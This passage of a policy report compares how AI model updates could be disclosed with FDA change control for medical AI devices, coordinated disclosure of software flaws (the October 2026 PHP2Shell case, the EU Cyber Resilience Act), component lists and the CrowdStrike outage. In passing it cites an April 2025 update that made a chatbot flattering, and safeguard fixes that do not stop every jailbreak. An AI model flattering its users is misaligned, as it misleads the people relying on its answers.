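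xAI has tested both arguments against California's training-data law. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was a preliminary decision about a different kind of disclosure, so it doesn't settle whether a duty to announce model changes would survive.

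A dated entry recording that an alias now points to a new snapshot looks like the plain factual disclosure that *Zauderer* allows. A duty to tell users that an update has made a model more biased, or less safe for vulnerable people, would be easier to challenge, because companies and their critics disagree about what those words mean. SB 53's risk summaries fall in between, though the company reports its own assessment under its own framework and need not adopt the state's opinion. The legally safest rule would first require dates, versions and components, along with measured results where the company already has them.

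Small firms object to the cost. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, complained that Anthropic's October 2026 draft used a threshold of 10^25 operations and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern about fixed thresholds is reasonable, since computation gets cheaper and more companies can afford a given amount each year. But Kaplan's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 already does not cover models from one of the richest developers. Raising or lowering the threshold can fix only one of these problems at a time.

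A revenue test protects small firms more directly. Under SB 53, a start-up that trained a frontier model would publish only the short report and could not be fined. H.R. 8094 has no revenue test, and a small company could fall under its vague capability condition. That company would get templates, meetings with an FTC expert and three months without penalties. This help might be enough for a firm that only has to keep a list of its edits, but it is much less likely to be enough for one that also has to test its model on medicine, hiring, elections and the bill's many other sensitive subjects.

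Small firms are also customers. For a business like Darcy's, the cost of having no notice could easily exceed the cost of writing one.

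## Change control for medical devices in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated changes to products already in use, and it now applies those rules to medical software that contains AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA had granted 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled devices by June 2026, mostly for tools that read scans. About 96% went through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

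### When a change needs a new submission

A company with a cleared device must make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device (21 CFR 807.81) or a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for the riskiest devices, which need full premarket approval. In general, any change that affects their safety or effectiveness requires a submission.

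*FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a note from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, explains that even a change meant to significantly improve clinical outcomes will probably require a new 510(k). Sincerely believing that an update makes the product better, as OpenAI did in April 2025, doesn't exempt a company from review.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turned the rule into a series of questions. The company first asks whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared. If so, it need only document the change. Otherwise, it asks whether the change could introduce or alter a risk of significant harm, whether it affects a safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. If the answer to any of these is yes, the company needs to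 submit a new 510(k).

The company answers these questions itself. If it decides that no submission is needed, it records the change and its reasoning in its own files, which FDA inspectors can read but customers can't. Companies with fully approved devices must also list smaller changes in periodic reports to the agency. The company's answer matters because adding a note to its files takes an afternoon, while the FDA's target for deciding on a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions.

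### Approving software that is meant to change

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This approach suits a hip implant, but software that learns from data can improve whenever its maker retrains it. Because retraining may well affect the software's accuracy significantly, each improvement could require another submission to the FDA.

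*Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen, describes the "update problem" that regulators face with medical software that can learn. If a regulator authorises only the version it examined, patients lose much of the benefit of that learning. If it lets the software keep learning, doctors will soon be using a version the agency has not examined. The article argues that regulators should put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into written plans for future changes.

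Their case for monitoring is strong, because an unchanged algorithm will make different mistakes if a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating a different mix of patients. But the FDA put much of its effort into advance plans, which it had proposed earlier in 2019. Monitoring is still weak. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it.

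### Plans agreed in advance

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make the changes the plan describes without another submission. The agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

A plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out in detail.

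The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the company expects changes to occur, whether software or staff will make them, and whether they will apply to every device or only those at certain hospitals. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) sets the same limit.

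The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the passing score before anyone sees the results. The test data must be separate from the training data and should usually come from different hospitals.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks. It should also consider how the changes affect one another, which is where OpenAI's April 2025 update failed.

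The company has to follow the plan closely. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as the plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Selling the device after a significant departure from the plan would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the product or seek an injunction.

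Changing the plan also usually requires a new submission, so a company can't loosen its own limits shortly before an update that would exceed them. California's SB 53 arguably allows companies to do that. The EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be.

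#### A lung scan reader

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1.

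The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as version 1. Its sensitivity (how well it detects the disease) and specificity (how well it rules the disease out) could each be no more than 10 percentage points lower than version 1's. The developers ran both versions on scans of 300 patients whose diagnoses doctors had already established, usually with the help of a tissue sample.

| | Detected, of 83 patients with the disease | Ruled out, of 217 patients without it |
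|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 34 (41.0%) | 188 (86.6%) |
| Version 2 | 37 (44.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Difference in percentage points | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.2 to +9.1 | −0.5 to +3.7 |
| Largest fall allowed | −10 | −10 |

For version 2 to pass, the plausible range for the true difference between the versions, not just the difference measured in these patients, had to stay above −10 points, because a small sample can mislead. Both ranges are well above −10, so the study is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse. They also include zero, and the whole gain in detection came to three patients, so the study is weak evidence that version 2 is better.

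The margin is generous, since ten percentage points of sensitivity is about eight of the 83 patients. If the uncertainty had been about the same, version 2 could have detected roughly four fewer patients than version 1 and still passed. A lung specialist would want to know about such a decline, even though the plan allowed it. Averages can also hide poor performance in particular groups. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

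The software's own developers ran the study on the same 300 patients they had used to validate version 1. Using the same patients makes the comparison between versions fairer. But the scans date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how version 2 performs on the newest machines. Repeatedly testing new versions on the same patients may also lead developers to choose versions that happen to suit those patients.

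A company cannot use its change control plan to add a new purpose to a device. The FDA's guidance gives the example of software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The plan covers retraining the software to reach a stated sensitivity and making it work with more X-ray machines. If the company also trains the software to detect a collapsed lung, the company needs to make a new submission, however accurate the new function is.

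#### What users learn

The FDA recommends that companies disclose on a device's label that it uses machine learning, that it has an authorised change plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the company should update the label with a description of the change, the device's current performance and the data behind it, and explain how users will hear about updates, for example through a version history. Public summaries should also describe the planned changes and how the company will test them, without revealing trade secrets.

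Most of this is advice, but the law lets the FDA require particular labelling as part of a change control plan. The FDA can also require a company to notify people if the device doesn't work as the plan intended.

The guidance also asks companies how they will show the version number to users viewing a result, when they would return to an earlier version, and whether users can refuse an update. It asks whether companies will rerun past patients' data through the new version and tell people if the answers differ in a clinically important way. A version number beside each result would have saved testers of Claude Fable 5 from searching logs to find out which model had answered.

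Of the change plans that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found in FDA records, 74% described how the company would notify users (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Among those, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on messages in the software, 30% on writing to customers directly and 18% on release notes. Many used more than one method. Revising only the instructions does little to inform a radiologist who learned to use the software two years ago and has no reason to read them again.

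#### How many devices have plans

Dabek and colleagues found change control plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies probably counted different sets of devices. The FDA has authorised about 279 AI devices a year since 2023, so 168 looks low for a full year.

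By either count, most companies don't use a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers to adoption have not been identified. Companies may be put off by the work of deciding years ahead what they will change and how they will test the result. Some may also change their software significantly so rarely that a plan would be wasted effort. The low uptake suggests that AI developers might not volunteer for something similar.

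### How the FDA treats safety fixes

When a company corrects a device in use or removes it from the market to reduce a risk to health, it must report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting (21 CFR Part 806). A software repair counts as a correction. Because the report is due after the repair begins, it does not delay the repair. If a correction was not meant to reduce a risk to health, the company usually only has to record the correction and its reason for not reporting it.

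A company that files the report must still follow the rule on new submissions, because a fix can itself be a significant change. Arnall Golden Gregory notes that the FDA has separate guidance for changes companies make during a recall. Reverting to the cleared version avoids making a new significant change, because it only restores a specification the FDA has already accepted.

Security flaws get lighter treatment under the FDA's 2016 guidance on cybersecurity for devices already on sale. That treatment depends on whether the remaining risk to patients is acceptable, which the guidance calls "controlled".

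| Type of fix | What the company must do | Report under Part 806 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine security update, or a flaw whose risk is controlled | Keep a record | No |
| Security flaw whose risk is uncontrolled | Tell customers within 30 days of learning of the flaw and distribute a fix within 60 | Not if it meets these deadlines and the other conditions |
| Other correction to reduce a risk to health | Correct the device | Yes, within ten working days |

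The FDA waives the formal report for an uncontrolled flaw if the company warns customers and repairs the device quickly. The company must also know of no serious injuries or deaths from the flaw and belong to an organisation through which companies share information about security threats. When it warns customers, it must suggest ways to reduce the risk until the fix is ready.

That bargain partly answers the worry that reporting duties make companies postpone fixes, since a company that fixes a flaw quickly has less paperwork. But the company judges for itself whether the risk is controlled, so it may be tempted to classify a serious flaw as a minor one. The deadlines suit equipment that hospitals have to update machine by machine, but sixty days would be far too long for a chatbot developer that can change its safety classifier for everyone at once.

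### Devices built on someone else's model

The FDA's rules assume that the company selling a device controls what is in it, but a company that builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google may not control that model. In August 2026 the agency asked for views on this issue in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stressed that the paper did not propose any policy change.

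Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency is considering a range of ways to regulate changes to devices that use generative AI, from a note in the company's files to authorisation before release. The paper recognises that a device can change through its prompts, document retrieval and guardrails as well as its model. It also asks how the company selling the device should detect and evaluate changes made by the model's developer.

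The FDA's quality rules already provide part of an answer. Since February 2026 they have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485. It requires a device maker's purchasing terms to include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that could stop its product from meeting the buyer's requirements. Jack Darcy lacked this notice when Google changed Gemini. But the buyer is responsible for obtaining the agreement, and a small medical software company may have little chance of getting Google to sign. The company can instead use a snapshot until the developer retires it.

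The FDA has also suggested letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which companies could then refer to in their own submissions. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their products were safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The information could help the FDA understand a model whose developer won't share details with its customers, but those customers would not learn from the filing alone when the model changed.

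According to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, more than 500 comments arrived, and their advice differed widely. Even the FDA, the agency with the longest experience of supervising changes to AI products, has not settled how to handle changes that come from a general-purpose model.

### How far the medical model can stretch

Change control for medical devices depends on each device having a stated use, a measurable error rate and a particular version that a regulator has authorised. General-purpose AI models have none of these in the same sense.

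Fibresolve has one purpose, so the FDA can tell when an update goes beyond it. People use ChatGPT to write code, draft letters and talk about their divorces, and OpenAI did not choose most of those uses. Developers routinely teach chatbots new skills, a change that would require a new FDA submission for a medical device. The comparison with medical devices works better for a product built on a model. Darcy's app was not a medical device, but it had a clear purpose, and he could have tested whether an update still served it if he had received the new version in advance.

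The Fibresolve test also relied on a confirmed diagnosis for each patient. Some of a chatbot's tasks have correct answers, but there is no agreed right amount of warmth, caution or detail. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA thinks generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, even though these products have a medical purpose. A developer could still set limits on a few measurements, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests from a fixed list. Suppose it promises that refusals will rise by no more than two percentage points. If the old version refused 30 of 1,000 requests and the new one refuses 80, the rise is five points and the update breaks the promise. The limit would have helped Darcy only if the list included requests like his. A plan also can't limit a quality nobody measures. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, so its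 update would probably have passed.

The third difference, prior authorisation, is the hardest to remove. The FDA can punish a departure from a plan because it authorised the plan and the device together. No American agency authorised GPT-4o, and the EU's AI Office receives reports on the riskiest models but does not approve them. Requiring authorisation would also slow releases. DeepSeek put ten releases behind one alias in nineteen months. At 90 days each, reviewing them one after another would have taken about thirty months. Some releases might not have needed review, and reviews could overlap, but even a one-month delay would be hard to justify for an update that reduced the mixing of Chinese and English.

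Three of the FDA's methods could work without prior approval.

A developer could publish limits in advance and give notice when an update exceeds them. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort after finding that lower effort gave only slightly worse results on most tasks. If it had already published how large a loss it would accept without warning, customers could have judged whether "slightly" was acceptable for their work. For such limits to be of much use, developers would need to announce any loosening of them before the next update. They would also have to tell users about some changes within the limits, which is the problem Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure thresholds address.

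The duty to keep internal records of changes would be easy to apply to AI developers. They could log the date of every change to a model, system prompt, classifier or routing rule, along with the reason for not announcing any change they kept private. A regulator investigating a complaint could then reconstruct what happened, without the public having to read about every small adjustment. The FDA's requirement works because the agency can inspect the records. California has no routine way to check what developers record, so the same duty would achieve less there unless the state gained the power to do so.

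For urgent safety changes, the most useful part of the medical device system is that companies can fix the problem first and report it soon afterwards. Ten working days is a reasonable deadline for reporting to a regulator, since the company needs to find out what went wrong, but customers whose software has stopped working need to be told sooner. The exemption for restoring a cleared version is also worth copying, because it would let a developer undo a harmful update without waiting for permission or completing a new evaluation.

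## Patch disclosure and component lists in software security

Software companies often have to warn customers about a dangerous flaw without helping the people who would exploit it. AI developers face the same problem when they announce fixes to a model's safeguards. The software industry handles it through a process called coordinated disclosure, and an EU law has recently set deadlines for parts of that process.

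### From private report to public record

A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw and, if it is real, write a fix. Until the fix is ready, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an agreement called an embargo. The maintainers then release the fix and publish a description of the flaw. Many researchers set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists, so that a company can't ignore them indefinitely.

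A small group of volunteers and paid developers handles security reports for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.

Most published flaws get an identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A typical record, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544 (GCVE-0-2026-17544)*, lists the affected versions of PHP and credits the person who found the flaw. Anyone running PHP 8.4.23 can see that they have the flaw and that 8.4.24 fixes it. Release notes use the same identifiers. *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes PHP's changelog, which lists the identifiers beside the fixes. One entry covers an upgrade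 to libgd, an image library that other people develop and PHP includes.

AI developers have no shared catalogue of this kind. In the spring of 2026, people complaining about Claude Code could not tell whether they were all describing the same fault, and they had no catalogue number to search for.

### Why a fix helps attackers

An attacker can find the flaw that a software fix repairs by comparing the old code with the new and working out what the changed lines used to allow. Anyone who has not yet installed the fix is then open to an attack that few people could have made before the fix was released.

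The time available for installing fixes has shrunk. The average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. After WordPress, the website software, fixed a serious pair of flaws in July 2026, a working demonstration of the attack was public in less than six hours, the security company Brandefense estimated.

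Keeping quiet about a flaw does not guarantee safety either. In April 2026 the maker of cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, published a warning about a flaw. According to webhosting.today (2026), a hosting company had seen attempts to exploit it about 64 days earlier. Those attackers already knew about the flaw, so customers would have been better off with an earlier warning.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

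On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either flaw let someone without an account run code on a server. The embargo on details of the flaws had already failed, so the case shows what each party did when the usual disclosure process broke down.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | A researcher at the security company Calif reports the flaws privately |
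| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit them |
| 19 October | Rumours appear on social media |
| 20 October | The PHP team announces a release for the next day |
| 21 October, early | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes the fix before the agreed time |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes |
| 21 October, 16:21 UTC | A second form of attack reaches one company's decoys |

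The PHP team had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work stalled repeatedly because the team could not agree on a repair. Each option risked breaking existing websites or extensions, and nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. In 2026, audits with AI tools made the danger clear. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits independently found the same flaws as Calif, which suggests that attackers could have found them too. The flaw reported in 2024 had gone unfixed for about two years, which shows the risk of secrecy without a deadline.

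The team had planned to publish on 22 October, The Hacker News reported, but moved the release forward by a day after Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. The team said it could not have released the fix immediately because it was still packaging it.

The announcement of 20 October gave people time to prepare. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the announcement included the hour of the release and the severity of the flaws, 9.2 out of 10, but not their nature or the affected versions. The team also reserved the right to release sooner if details leaked or attacks began.

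Chainguard had received the fix in advance so that its customers could install it as soon as the embargo ended, but it published the fix early. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of PHP's developers, objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. Amazon's record of an attempt on 17 October suggests that somebody knew about the flaws early, though an attempt is much weaker evidence than a working attack. Whether or not the reports were right, publishing early protected Chainguard's customers but put other companies' customers at some risk.

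#### What happened after the release

*Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security agencies told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites down. Some Japanese banks also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

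Attackers quickly tried to exploit the flaw. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a security company's report on its decoy servers, dates one form of attack to about 16 hours before the fix and another to less than two and a half hours after it. Owners of real servers were slower to update. Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026) cites figures from the scanning company Censys showing that, on 22 October, over 41 million internet-facing PHP services were on affected versions and about one million were on fixed ones. These figures may overstate how many services were still vulnerable, because some distributors repair software without changing its version number. But PHP's own fixes covered only version 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

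Even so, the expected wave of break-ins did not come that week. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on 26 October. One Dutch laboratory had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. Nobody had reported widespread exploitation. The first days were probably quiet because the flaws were hard to use. Modern systems shuffle the layout of a program's memory, which defeated most of the attack code in circulation. The fixes can't be the reason, since only about one service in forty had them on 22 October.

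Reports of attacks were also missing partly because they came late. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) says that on 29 October the security company GreyNoise counted six successful attacks and another, Dream, described 24 compromised firewalls. Most of the firewall attacks had taken place on 23 and 24 October. By 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited".

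The October release did not finish the repair either. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP project fixed seven more critical problems in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix. Another flaw had become public two days after the October release and was still unfixed in mid-November. A notice that a problem is solved can therefore be premature in ordinary software too.

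In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The people who took sites offline could not have known that most attack code would fail. For designing a disclosure rule, it is more useful to know that the PHP team announced the danger, its severity and a time for action a day before it published the details.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

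The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, six weeks before the PHP emergency, and cover products already on the market. Most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

Under Article 14, a manufacturer must notify a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or when a severe incident affects the product's security.

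| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

None of these deadlines delays a repair, because the manufacturer can release one without anyone's permission. The first warning can also be short, since the manufacturer does not have to describe the flaw fully until the final report, when it has a fix or workaround to offer its customers.

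The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Article 14 sets no specific deadline for this, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the national team can inform users itself. The maker of the 24 compromised firewalls would have these duties if it sells them in the EU, even though other people wrote the faulty code.

Three of the rules that apply from December 2027 bear directly on change notices.

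Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from updates that add or change features, where technically feasible. Customers can then install a security fix without also accepting changes to the product's features. Separate updates also make it harder for a company to present a commercial change as a security measure.

Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and its effects, along with help for users. In justified cases, where publication would do more harm than good, the Act allows a delay until users have had a chance to install the fix. If manufacturers had to wait until every user had installed it, a flaw like those in PHP might never be published.

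Where applicable, products must also install security updates automatically by default and let users easily opt out or temporarily postpone them.

These rules fit hosted AI models poorly. The Act covers a company's servers if one of its products needs them to work, so it probably covers the servers behind a chatbot's phone app but may not cover the same chatbot used through a web browser. The Act is also about weaknesses that attackers can exploit, which might include a jailbreak but would not include GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Code's forgetfulness.

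### Lists of components

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that on the day of the PHP release, many operators first had to find out whether they ran PHP at all. PHP is often hidden inside other products. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria mentions old home routers, storage devices and business appliances. Owners of the compromised firewalls might never have thought of themselves as PHP users.

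A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a product. In 2021 the US Commerce Department set out the minimum an SBOM should contain. Each entry gives the component's supplier, name, version and any other identifiers, and shows which other component includes it. The list also records who compiled it and when. Because the format is machine-readable, a hospital with lists for all its equipment could have searched them for PHP in minutes on 21 October.

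A buyer can also compare the lists for two versions of a product. In this invented example, a firewall company has released an update:

| Component | Firewall version 6.1 | Firewall version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 8.4.26 | 8.4.27 |
| Image library | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Web server | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The SBOM shows the buyer that the new version contains PHP's October fix and that the other two components have not changed. It does not describe what PHP 8.4.27 does differently or what the firewall company changed in its own code. She can look up the PHP changes in PHP's release notes, but an SBOM is useful in this way only because other people publish notes under the same version numbers.

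#### Who must provide one

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to compile a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers at least the components a product uses directly, so it may omit components inside other components. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list or give it to customers, so a buyer who wants it still has to negotiate for it. Regulators can ask for it.

The United States has no general SBOM requirement. A 2021 executive order promoted SBOMs for software sold to the federal government. From 2022, agencies had to collect signed statements from suppliers about their security practices and could also ask for an SBOM. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew this government-wide policy and left each agency to decide what to require. Medical devices are the main exception. Since 2023, companies seeking FDA authorisation for a device with software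 that can connect to the internet have had to submit an SBOM.

In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding items to the minimum contents of a software component list, including a hash of each component. A hash would let a buyer check that a file is the one listed, much as Replicate's labels do for the models it hosts.

#### Extending the list to AI

Two widely used formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs) can also describe AI models. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for models and datasets in 2024. Developers can use them to record a model's type, training data, test results and known limitations. Filling in these fields is voluntary, and neither format requires developers to list system prompts or routing rules.

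The US Army considered asking its suppliers for such a list, an "AI bill of materials", but backed away in 2024 after companies objected that it could expose their intellectual property. The Army considered a shorter summary instead. The companies' objection is reasonable if the list itemises training data but, as with change notices, weak if it gives only version numbers.

A bigger problem is that a conventional SBOM describes what was in a product when its maker built it, whereas a product that uses a hosted model calls that model afresh for every request. If Jack Darcy had compiled an SBOM for his app in April 2025, it might have named the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry would have looked just as correct on 7 May, after Google had pointed that name to a different model. The list is useful only if each name keeps referring to the same model, or if the model's developer publishes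 a dated list of what each name currently refers to.

Even then, a component list would help mainly with tracing faults. It would have recorded Anthropic's faulty caching change of 26 March only as a new version of Claude Code, like every other change to the tool that month.

### The CrowdStrike update

Rapid security updates can do serious harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a small file to help its Falcon software recognise new methods of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* uses the incident as a warning about AI updates, whose effects are harder to predict.

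Falcon supplied 20 pieces of information for the file's rules to examine, but the new rules required a 21st. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have accessed, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike had a tool that checked such files before release, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

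Some customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would encounter any faults first. But that setting covered only the program, not the frequent small files specifying what it should look for, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. Anthropic's promise about snapshots has a similar gap. It covers a model's weights but not the safety classifiers around them, so a customer who chooses a snapshot can still receive a change that causes trouble.

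After the crash, CrowdStrike began to release these files in stages, checking the results on a small group of machines before going further. It also gave customers control over when and where the files are installed, and promised to describe the files in release notes that customers could subscribe to.

Release notes would not have prevented the crash, because CrowdStrike did not know about the fault and would have described the update as a routine improvement, as OpenAI did with its own in April 2025. Releasing the update in stages would have limited the crash to far fewer machines. Customers who receive a staged update last wait longer for protection against a new attack, but a wait of some hours usually does less harm than a faulty update that reaches everyone. When a fix stops an attack already under way, waiting can do more harm, and a developer may have to skip most of the stages.

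### Hosted and installed software

Coordinated disclosure developed for software that each customer installs. Hosted AI models differ from such software in ways that affect when it is safe to issue a notice and how customers can act on it.

| | Installed software | Hosted AI model | Open model that people download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies a fix | Each owner | The developer or host | Each owner |
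| How long the old version survives | Often years | Until the developer or host replaces it | Indefinitely |
| What attackers can study | The old and new code | Mostly the model's answers | The old and new weights |
| Whether a customer can refuse | Usually | Usually not | Yes |

The usual reason for delaying publication is to give customers time to install the fix, but customers of a hosted model have nothing to install. When Anthropic replaces a classifier on its own servers, it leaves nothing like the 41 million PHP services that were still unpatched on 22 October. Attackers also can't download the old and new classifiers to compare them, so they can only send requests and see which ones fail.

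A developer can therefore announce a completed fix to a hosted model sooner than a software company can safely publish the details of a flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act permits companies to delay disclosure until users can install the fix. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is when the new version has reached all the servers, which may be minutes or a day after the rollout begins.

Several exceptions weaken this argument. Some users stay on the old version for a while when a company releases a fix gradually or repairs its newest model before its older snapshots. Other companies' clouds may update on their own schedules. Open models are like PHP, since nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy replace it. In all these cases, a developer has a reason to withhold details until the people responsible for the remaining copies have had a chance to act.

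#### Partial fixes

A fix to a model is also more likely to be partial than a fix to conventional software. A programmer can often correct the line of code that caused a flaw and show that the old attack no longer works, but no single line makes a model answer a harmful question. Even the classifier Anthropic trained in June 2026 did not block the reported technique every time, and a slightly different technique might have got past it more often. The difference is one of degree, since conventional software fixes can also be incomplete, as PHP's October fix was.

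When a fix is only partial, a developer is justified in withholding the attack method for longer, but not in hiding that something changed. Security researchers already make this distinction. Trail of Bits announced that it had a working attack on PHP, and its chief executive described how well it worked, but by 26 October the company had not released the code. An AI developer could similarly announce a fix at once and withhold the explanation for as long as explaining it could help someone misuse the model.

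The delay should still have a limit. The PHP team spent two years undecided about a flaw that seemed hard to exploit, and a developer could treat a jailbreak that is hard to fix the same way. A rule could give developers around 90 days, a period many security researchers already use, to either publish the details or explain to a regulator why they remain dangerous.

#### Customers who cannot refuse

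Customers have less control over changes to hosted models than over changes to software they run themselves. A security notice about PHP is useful because the company that gets it can test the fix on a spare server, postpone it for a night, or take its website offline until it is ready. A business that uses a hosted model usually learns of a change to a classifier after the change has started affecting its own customers, and it can't go back to the earlier version.

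A notice published with the change is therefore enough for security, but it often comes too late for businesses to keep their products working. An urgent fix still has to take priority, even if it breaks some products. For a planned change, the developer could let businesses try the new version beforehand and could keep the old one available for a short time. CrowdStrike gave its customers this kind of control only after an update had failed.

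The Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates to be provided separately from feature updates "where technically feasible". A similar rule for AI models would help prevent a developer from releasing an urgent filter together with a new personality and using the filter's urgency to avoid giving notice of the personality change. Separation is easy for system prompts, classifiers and routing rules, which a developer can change one at a time. It is much harder for retraining, where a single run may alter a model's refusals, tone and mathematical ability together. The Act's qualification would allow for such cases, but a developer that can't separate the changes could still say that the update contains both kinds.

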